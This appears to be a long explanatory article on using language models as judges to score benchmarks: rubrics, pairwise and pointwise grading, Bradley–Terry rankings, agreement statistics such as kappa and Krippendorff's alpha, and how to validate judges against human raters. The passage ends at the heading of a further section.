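# Benchmarks scored by language-model judges: averaging, agreement between judges, and reproducible model comparison

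## How a benchmark scored by language models works, and the case for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to several AI models to compare them. Some benchmarks have an answer key. If the questions are multiple-choice, for example, a few lines of code can count how often a model picked the right option. Many other benchmarks have no key because they ask for a letter, a summary, a research report or medical advice, and these tasks have many good answers. Another language model, called the judge (or autograder or autorater in some papers), usually marks the answers. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The models whose answers the judge marks are the candidate models.

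Developers also use judges to supply reward signals in training and to filter synthetic data, as You, Cai and colleagues describe in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). A judge is useful for comparing models if its scores rank the models correctly and someone who repeats the comparison gets the same ranking.

### Why judges came into use

Before language models could do the marking, researchers with open-ended answers on their hands could use a word-counting formula or hire people.

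The best-known formulas, BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer that a person wrote. This is tolerable for translation, where good answers tend to resemble each other, but good replies in conversation often differ. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a movie and a reasonable reply gets a BLEU score of 0 because its wording differs from the reference reply. In the same study, word-overlap scores had a small positive correlation with human ratings on Twitter chat and none on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

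People read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts took over an hour on average to grade a single comparison. An oncologist's labelling time can cost up to 500 dollars an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). Crowd workers charge far less, but language models are cheaper still. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Grading a long document costs more, but the price is still low. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, 2,304 gradings by Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 629 dollars, or 27 cents each. At that price, a team can grade every new model as it comes out.

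### One item, from question to number

In an invented example, a benchmark item reads, "My landlord has kept my deposit of 900 pounds. Write a short letter asking for it back." The benchmark's software sends this to two candidate models, here called Alder and Birch, and stores their replies. Alder's letter is polite, names the sum and asks for payment within 14 days. Birch's letter is longer, and it is also polite and names the sum, but it sets no date and cites a law that does not exist.

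The software then assembles the judge prompt, which contains the item, one or both answers, instructions on what to look for and the required reply format. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave the method its name, described the two basic forms of reply that a prompt can ask for.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives both letters and outputs a verdict that Alder's is better, Birch's is better, or they tie. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so many pipelines run the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and a tie otherwise.

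In single-answer grading, the judge sees one letter and gives it a pointwise score, say 8 out of 10 for Alder and 6 for Birch. This needs one call per answer, whereas in pairwise comparison the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (30 models make 435 pairs for every item). Zheng and colleagues thought that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. The two methods can also contradict each other. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024, *LLMs-as-Judges*) note in their survey that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side.

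A bare mark out of ten leaves the judge to decide what counts. Many recent benchmarks therefore supply a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for this kind of marking, separates holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall score, from analytic ones, where the judge rules on each criterion separately and each carries a positive or negative weight. An analytic rubric for the deposit letter might look like this:

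| Criterion | Points | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the sum owed | 4 | met | met |
| Sets a date for payment | 4 | met | not met |
| Is polite | 2 | met | met |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −3 | not met | met |

The usual score is the total points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the highest possible total. Alder gets 10 out of 10, or 100%. Birch gets 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 out of 10, or 30%. *CoCA* (2026), a paper on training models with rubrics, uses a similar method. Its judge prompt lists all the criteria at once, and the judge must write PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT after each number. If a criterion has several parts, an answer must satisfy all of them.

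If a question has a correct answer, the prompt can also include a worked solution. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues with ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem on its own and its solution was then included in the grading prompt.

The judge replies in text, which a program has to turn into a number. This step, called parsing, can be done in several ways. In *JudgeArena*, an open-source package for running such benchmarks, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) ask the judge for two scores from 0 to 10 and convert the gap into a preference between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−0.3 × gap)). If Alder scores 8 and Birch scores 6, Alder gets 0.65 of a win, whereas a plain verdict would have given it a whole win.

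Parsing also fails sometimes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-element checklists, and 30 of the outputs did not contain ten clean verdicts. All 30 came from three of the fifteen questions, two of which lost all their answers. Dropping such cases without reporting them changes the set of items that the benchmark tests.

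After parsing the mark, the software repeats the procedure for every item and averages the marks. On MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, a model's pointwise score is the mean of 160 marks. Sorting the models by their means gives the ranking.

### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts), compare every candidate with the same baseline model, so the candidates' win rates can be compared directly. Raw win rates are misleading when models have faced different opponents, because a model that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak models may be worse than one that wins half against strong ones.

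The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with this. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

Equal strengths give 50%. To fit the model, software looks for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses as probable as possible.

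Suppose Alder beats Birch on 75 of 100 items, Birch beats a third model, Cedar, on 60 of 100, and nobody has compared Alder with Cedar. The gap in strength between Alder and Birch is the logarithm of the odds, ln(75/25) = 1.10, and the gap between Birch and Cedar is ln(60/40) = 0.41. Only differences matter, so Cedar's strength can be set at 0, which puts Birch at 0.41 and Alder at 1.50. The formula predicts that Alder would beat Cedar 82% of the time. The Elo ratings on some leaderboards put the same strengths on a different scale, where Alder would be 261 points above Cedar.

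In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this method to rank models on a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. They chose pairwise votes because it is hard to get that many people to mark replies on the same scale. Each model's estimated strength has a confidence interval, and its rank is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank. The arithmetic is the same when a language-model judge replaces the visitors.

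Bradley–Terry assumes that strengths lie along a single line, but judges' preferences do not always fit this assumption. Li and colleagues note that a judge may prefer Alder to Birch and Birch to Cedar without preferring Alder to Cedar. No set of strengths can reproduce these preferences, so the fitted values are a compromise.

### The MT-Bench study of 2023

Much of the early confidence in judges comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on MT-Bench. They collected answers to its 80 questions from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed 81% of the time.

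Those figures leave out ties. When ties are included, and GPT-4's verdict is ruled a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random verdicts would have agreed 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Excluding ties removes roughly a third of the votes, so "over 80%" describes the cases in which both sides had a clear preference.

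Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4 had noticed something they had missed or whether they were persuaded by a fluent explanation, which can be convincing even when it is wrong.

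We cannot assume that the agreement rates of 2023, or the faults that the study found in GPT-4, hold for a judge in use today, because both the judges and the candidates have changed. The judges that Lushtaku and colleagues compared in 2026 include Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and freely downloadable models such as Gemma 4. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that work as agents, which run the code, open the files or look up the source before they give a verdict.

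### Reliability, validity and three kinds of error

Two terms from the social sciences, reliability and validity, help describe what can go wrong. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, with the same judge or another one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines validity as "the extent to which a measurement procedure measures what it purports to measure". A judge that awarded one point for every ten words would be perfectly reliable, because it would give each deposit letter the same mark on every run, but its marks would be almost useless. An instrument can therefore be reliable without being valid, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*.

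*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. When ranking models, it also helps to distinguish systematic error that affects every candidate equally from systematic error that affects some more than others.

- Noise is error without a pattern: the judge gives Alder's letter an 8 on one run and a 7 on the next.
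- Common bias affects all candidate models alike: the judge gives every letter one point too many.
- Model-specific bias favours or penalises some candidates more than others: the judge likes bullet points, and Birch uses them far more often than Alder does.

A model's average score is then the sum of its true average quality, the common bias, its model-specific bias and the remaining noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items. If it is independent between items and has a standard deviation of one point per item, that falls to 0.05 points in the average over 400 items. Common bias does not shrink, but it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Suppose Alder's true average is 7.0 and Birch's is 6.8. A judge that adds a point to every score gives them 8.0 and 7.8, which is the right order. If the judge also gives Birch an extra half point for its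 bullet points, the scores are 8.0 and 8.3, and the order is wrong. Adding more items does not fix this, because averaging does not reduce model-specific bias.

A judge's leniency is a common bias only if the same judge marks every model. If a lenient judge marked Alder and a strict one marked Birch, the difference between the judges would become part of the measured difference between the models. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each judge two terms in its statistical model, a severity that applies to every candidate and an affinity for particular ones. *MeditronFO* (2026), which presents a set of methods for building medical language models, used a judge that was more lenient than a medical benchmark's original judge on some types of criteria and stricter on others. A single constant could not correct for the difference,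 so the paper compares models only under the same judge and does not set their scores beside published ones.

### The argument in four premises

Chehbouni and colleagues identified four assumptions behind the use of language models as judges: that they can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. Using them to rank models requires a more specific argument, because a cheap and capable judge could still get the order wrong.

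1. A good judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Human raters differ among themselves, so their own rate of agreement is a natural target. The MT-Bench figures were the first well-known support for this, and newer benchmarks report similar comparisons. In *GDPval* an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, the two figures are 96.2% and 99.8%. (Both pairs are raw percentages, which include agreement by luck.)

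2. The judge's remaining errors average out or affect all models alike. In other words, they consist of noise and common bias, with too little model-specific bias to change the order. Katoch and colleagues, who reject this premise, describe it as a largely unexamined assumption of the whole field: that judges are neutral, interchangeable instruments whose quirks cancel out given enough data. Some benchmarks average the scores of several judges, a panel, in the hope that the quirks of different judges cancel as well.

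3. A human spot check can confirm this. People label a small sample of the judged answers, and if they mostly agree with the judge there, the researchers trust it on the rest. For *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing brain scans, a hand check of a random fifth of the scored results confirmed 261 of 272 verdicts. The check in *DRBench Pro* was more elaborate. Ten annotators at PhD level worked through 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion, two of them labelling each pair without seeing the judge's verdict and a third settling disagreements. All those pairs came from 12 reports.

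4. Anyone can rerun a fixed judge and prompt. A group of human raters is hard to bring together again, but a model version and a prompt can be written down. Li and colleagues call judges a "scalable and reproducible alternative to human evaluation", and Lushtaku and colleagues built their package to save the settings, software versions and individual verdicts of every run. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, a dated version of GPT-5.4 scored all 10,000 outputs three times over, and no average moved by more than 0.4 points.

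If all four premises hold, a judge gives the ranking that human raters would have given, for as many models and items as anyone cares to run, and other people can reproduce it. The second premise probably matters most. The first can hold even when the judge often disagrees with human raters. In *GDPval*, the grader's rate of agreement with experts is within five percentage points of the experts' rate of agreement with each other, yet the grader still disagrees with an expert on one comparison in three. Whether its ranking is right depends on how those disagreements are distributed across the models.

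## Checking a judge against people: agreement statistics and thresholds

A human spot check produces two lists of verdicts on the same answers, one from a person and one from the judge. The simplest way to compare them is raw agreement, $p_o$, the fraction of checked answers on which the two verdicts match.

Some of those matches come about by luck. Suppose two raters each pass 80% of the answers without reading any of them. They will both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes this chance agreement, $p_e$, out of the figure:

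$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of answers to which the first rater gives verdict $k$ (pass or fail, say), and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for the second rater. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 86 of 100 answers. Kappa then depends on how many answers they pass.

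| | Both pass | Only the person passes | Only the judge passes | Both fail | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 50 | 43 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Each passes 80 | 73 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the person failed only 20 answers, and the judge also failed 13 of them. The 7 it missed barely lower raw agreement because most answers were passes.

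A sample of 100 also gives an imprecise estimate of kappa. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}\,/\,(1-p_e)$, which comes to 0.108 in the second row, so the 95% interval is about ±0.21, from 0.35 to 0.77. At the bottom of that range, a judge with the same pass rate would catch about half of the bad answers, and at the top about four in five. The spot check is too small to distinguish these two judges, and narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 450 answers.

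Kappa also ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose the person passes 50 of 100 answers, and the judge passes the same 50 and 14 more. Raw agreement is 86% and kappa is 0.72, as in the first row, but the judge's pass rate is 64% and the person's is 50%. If the judge is this lenient with only one candidate model, that model gains 14 percentage points on the others. Publishing the table's four counts for each model would reveal this bias.

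*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found gaps of this kind with an older generation of judges, which marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers, averaged across all nine models, but still misstated a model's score by more than 10 points. With right-or-wrong marks, the error in a model's score cannot exceed the share of its answers that were marked mistakenly, so these judges must have disagreed with people on more than a tenth of that model's answers.

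Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the two raters' combined pass rate. They used kappa in an earlier version of the paper but dropped it because statisticians had documented theoretical problems with it. The choice rarely matters much in a spot check. In the example of the generous judge, pi is 0.71 and kappa is 0.72.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice when there are three or more raters, when some raters have skipped some answers, or when the verdicts are marks on a scale. It is defined as

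$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that researchers observe and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between marks, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Weighted versions of kappa do something similar for two raters. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha and plain kappa are usually almost identical.

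### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine companies on three sets of answer pairs that already had labels, and collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. The judges ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for judges that use reasoning before answering.

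| Test set | What the label records | Pairs | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Mean gap between raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 2,391 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 350 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | Which answer the test set marks as the better one | 2,981 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

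On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was at least 33.8 points below its raw agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, though it agreed with people 84.9% of the time. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to kappa removing matches that occur by chance. They put chance agreement at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible verdicts, spread fairly evenly.

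The arithmetic does not support that explanation. With raw agreement of 0.849 and chance agreement of one third, kappa would be 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which two raters reach only if the same verdict makes up more than 80% of each rater's judgments. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it. In the worked example above, chance agreement was 0.50 with balanced verdicts and 0.68 with lopsided ones.

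Ties probably account for the rest. The raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge agreed with people on about 67% of all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 for GPT-4 on MT-Bench when they counted ties. On this estimate, roughly half of the 34-point gap comes from the treatment of ties and half from chance correction. RewardBench has only two verdicts, and there Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 should give a kappa of about 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.90.

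Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement overstates how well a judge performs and that papers should report kappa alongside it. But their conversion of 85% agreement to a kappa of about 0.48 applies only to MT-Bench with ties handled this way. On evenly split pass/fail verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa varies across published medical studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Median raw agreement between judge and expert was 0.83 across 13 studies that reported it, and median kappa was 0.78 across 10. These medians are close but come from different sets of studies. In one study that reported both, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

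A judge that does well on one test set may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives 14), while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four places or more between test sets, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three test sets.

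Some of this movement is noise. When the 21 judges are ranked by kappa on MT-Bench, neighbours differ by less than 0.01 on average, while the sampling error of a single kappa is roughly ±0.03. But the test sets also measure different abilities, since MT-Bench tests whether a judge picks the answer people prefer and JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct one. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) are almost level on MT-Bench, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, but climb from 0.309 to 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts, but only 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. A spot check on one kind of answer is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge agrees with people on another kind.

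**Repeatability and position bias.** Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times, with each pair in both orders, and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score on MT-Bench, 0.992, but answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of its verdicts, where an unbiased judge would give each position 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and gave one position about 62%. A high repeatability score therefore does not rule out position bias, although the imbalance was only 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

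Most judges were less consistent on harder items. On average, swapping the order of the answers changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The figure rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell from 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answer length had almost no effect in this experiment. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt, and they warn against assuming the same holds for other prompts and tasks.

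### Where the thresholds come from

Authors usually compare their kappa or alpha with fixed thresholds. The best-known thresholds come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as arbitrary and used them to discuss an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Krippendorff proposed stricter limits for researchers who code texts. He advised them to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

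None of these numbers is derived from the accuracy a benchmark requires, which depends on how far apart the models' scores are and whether the judge's errors affect the models equally. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to separate a model that passes 80% of items from one that passes 40%, but even 0.9 may be too low for two models that are one point apart.

A judge can also meet a fixed kappa threshold on one benchmark and miss it on another, even with the same error rates on both. A judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the answers are good, 0.59 if 90% are good, and 0.43 if 95% are good. That is a drop from Krippendorff's "reliable" to well below his lower limit. Kappa will tend to fall in this way on any benchmark as the candidate models improve and pass more of its items.

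Zhu showed the same problem with KR-20, an older reliability statistic that measures whether the items of a checklist rank answers consistently. In his simulation, the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72%, but KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu therefore criticises another research group for concluding that a model is unfit to judge when its reliability falls below 0.7.

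### A threshold of 0.7 in practice

Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, gives an example of how much can depend on the choice of statistic. He compared situation reports written by humanitarian organisations during five disasters with reports written by language models from social media posts. In each report, judges marked 15 kinds of information, such as casualties or funding, as present, partly present or absent. To check the judges, Kumar marked 100 of these items himself, half from professional reports and half from machine-written ones, without seeing the judges' marks.

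His plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not specify which statistic to use. The scoring code he wrote beforehand used raw agreement, while some of his notes specified kappa, so he reported both. The intervals in this table use the approximate standard error formula given earlier.

| Judge | Entries compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
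| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.92 |

All four judges pass on raw agreement, but only Gemini passes on kappa. The raw agreement rule was easy to satisfy because Kumar had marked 72 of the 100 entries as present. A program that always answered "present" would have agreed with him 72% of the time and passed, with a kappa of 0. The kappa rule is stricter, but 100 entries are too few to apply it with confidence, since all four judges' intervals include 0.7.

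Luna's kappa was 0.76 on professional reports and 0.47 on machine-written ones, a difference the overall figures don't show. These numbers are rough, with 50 entries of each kind, but a judge that is less accurate on one kind can bias the comparison Kumar wanted to make between them. The judges also disagreed on the result for one of the disasters, Cyclone Idai. Gemini scored the best group of machine reports slightly above the professional ones (0.827 against 0.821, well within the margin of error), while the other three judges put the professional reports first.

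### Comparing the judge with another person

Researchers can use the rate at which people agree with each other as the target instead of a fixed number, as Zheng and colleagues did for MT-Bench and OpenAI did for GDPval. This target has the advantage of adjusting to the difficulty of the task.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a formal test on this idea. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and marked it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Han and colleagues then put 54 judges through two stages. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, and 36 judges managed this. Correlation alone is too weak a test, because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with people while rarely giving the same mark. In the second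 stage, Han and colleagues therefore calculated

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. They counted 23 judges as human-like because their $z$ lay between −1 and 1, and four more as "super-consistent" because theirs was above 1. The weak point is $\sigma_{\text{human}}$, which rests on only three pairs of people. If three annotators happen to agree with each other to very different degrees, $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is large and a mediocre judge can pass.

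A judge can exceed the rate at which people agree with each other without being unusually good, even though that rate is often called a ceiling. Suppose two people each give the right pass/fail verdict 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 74.5% of answers (0.85² + 0.15²). A perfect judge would agree with either of them 85% of the time, and a judge no better than they are would match their 74.5%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it had reached a limit. Careless annotators also lower the human rate, which makes it easier for a judge to match. Thakur and colleagues chose trivia questions partly to avoid this problem, since their annotators agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The best judge in their study fell clearly short of a person.

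Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether a language-model judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person. For each person, a significance test determines whether the judge does at least as well, and the judge passes if it does for at least half of them. This is better than comparing two averages because it accounts for sampling error and needs only a modest number of labels. However, the allowance and the one-half requirement are conventions too, and the test does not check whether the judge's errors favour a particular candidate model.

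### Rules for withholding a ranking

A threshold has more force if it decides in advance what the authors may publish. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, set such a rule for a benchmark in which four models explained their investment decisions and three judges marked the explanations from 1 to 5. Before collecting any scores, they committed themselves to the following limits on the average weighted kappa between pairs of judges:

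- at 0.4 or above, they could publish a ranking;
- from 0.2 to 0.4, they could report only a finding about the method;
- below 0.2, they had to stop and publish no ranking.

Chang and colleagues say that these are working limits, not general standards of quality. These limits have an advantage over Kumar's 0.7 because the statistic was fixed along with the number, so nobody could choose between statistics after seeing the results.

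The overall kappa was 0.72, well above the threshold. The rule was more useful for individual criteria. On "constraint awareness", which covers whether an explanation respects the limits set for the portfolio, kappa was only 0.20, so Chang and colleagues made no headline claim about it. They also ran a separate test, which found a problem that the overall kappa had missed: the three judges agreed well with each other but shared a strong bias against short answers. The test included 50 planted explanations that were correct but no longer than 60 tokens (words or parts of words), and the judges scored them 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones.

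This rule measures agreement between judges, so it cannot replace a check against people. Chang and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that experts have no special authority because they cannot tell a good investment decision from a lucky one before the returns are in. Norman and colleagues suggest different requirements for anyone who plans to use a judge: kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement, both orders of every pair, at least three repeats, and at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.

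### Items on which people reasonably disagree

All of these checks assume that each answer has one right verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this is false. Suppose raters must say whether the comment "Well, that was clever of him" is toxic. It could be sincere praise or a sneer. A careful rater may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, but must pick one if the form offers only those two options.

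Guerdan and colleagues describe this with the formula

$$O = F(E\,\theta)$$

$\theta$ records which sets of answers people consider reasonable: only "yes", only "no", or both. $E$ stands for slips of attention. $F$ describes how people choose when they find several answers reasonable but may give only one. $O$ is the distribution of labels the researcher sees.

Very different opinions can produce the same labels. If 60% of raters tick "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, perhaps 60% are sure it is and 40% are sure it is not. Or perhaps all of them find both answers reasonable and 60% happened to tick "yes". In the second case, every rater would accept a "no" from the judge, but the usual check counts it as an error. Another judge may score well just because it breaks ties the same way the raters do.

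Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect with five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with the usual check performed as much as 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable answer. They recommend letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it. This matters most for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, and less for rubric items such as whether a letter names a sum of money.

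How researchers combine several people's labels can make just as much difference. In one study from the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is a lenient test that gets easier as experts are added, while matching the majority is too strict if the experts had good reasons to disagree. If a paper reports only one of these figures, readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

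### Can agreement show that a judge is right?

Agreement with people shows that a judge measures what people measured, but Chehbouni and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the human labels may be poor. They point to SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that many researchers use to test judges. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together, although their instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences. Of three later papers that tested judges on these ratings, only one used that definition, and it added irrelevant material about "disfluency". Another used its own definition, and the third gave none. The scales also varied, from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 100. It is therefore unclear what a judge and the annotators agree about when their ratings match.

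*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how language-model judges can agree with each other more than experts do without being more correct. Three trained examiners and 26 language-model judges gave marks out of 10 to the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination. Everyone received the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the candidate's essay. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the three examiners and 0.77 among three leading judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). Because the sample is tiny, the 95% intervals are wide, at −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges.

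Almost all of the difference comes from one of the three questions. On the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the third, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the marking rules do not specify how serious this omission is. For three such answers, one examiner gave 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The three judges gave between 5.5 and 7, and all of them named the missing section in their explanations. Without these three answers, alpha rises to 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges.

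Of the 26 judges, 22 marked the disputed answers much as the two lenient examiners did, and none consistently marked them as the strict examiner did. The judges' higher alpha therefore reflects a shared reading of a rule that does not address the point, and does not show that this reading is correct. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge by its agreement with the average examiner will rule out any judge that takes the strict view. Three examiners are too few to tell how common that view is in the profession.

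The usual reply is that human labels are often the only reference available. If the judges share a mistake, comparing them with each other will not reveal it. Researchers can also collect better labels than those in SummEval by giving the person and the judge the same instructions, using several annotators, and publishing the disagreements along with the majority verdict. In the Thai study, the dispute between examiners revealed the gap in the marking rules, which the judges' agreement alone would have hidden.

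Planted answers of known quality, like the short explanations that Chang and colleagues wrote, offer a partial alternative, but they test only for faults that someone has already thought of. A person who reads a sample of real answers may notice other faults, and that person's labels can also help correct the judge's scores.

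## How much one judge's scores move with repeats, prompts and rating scales

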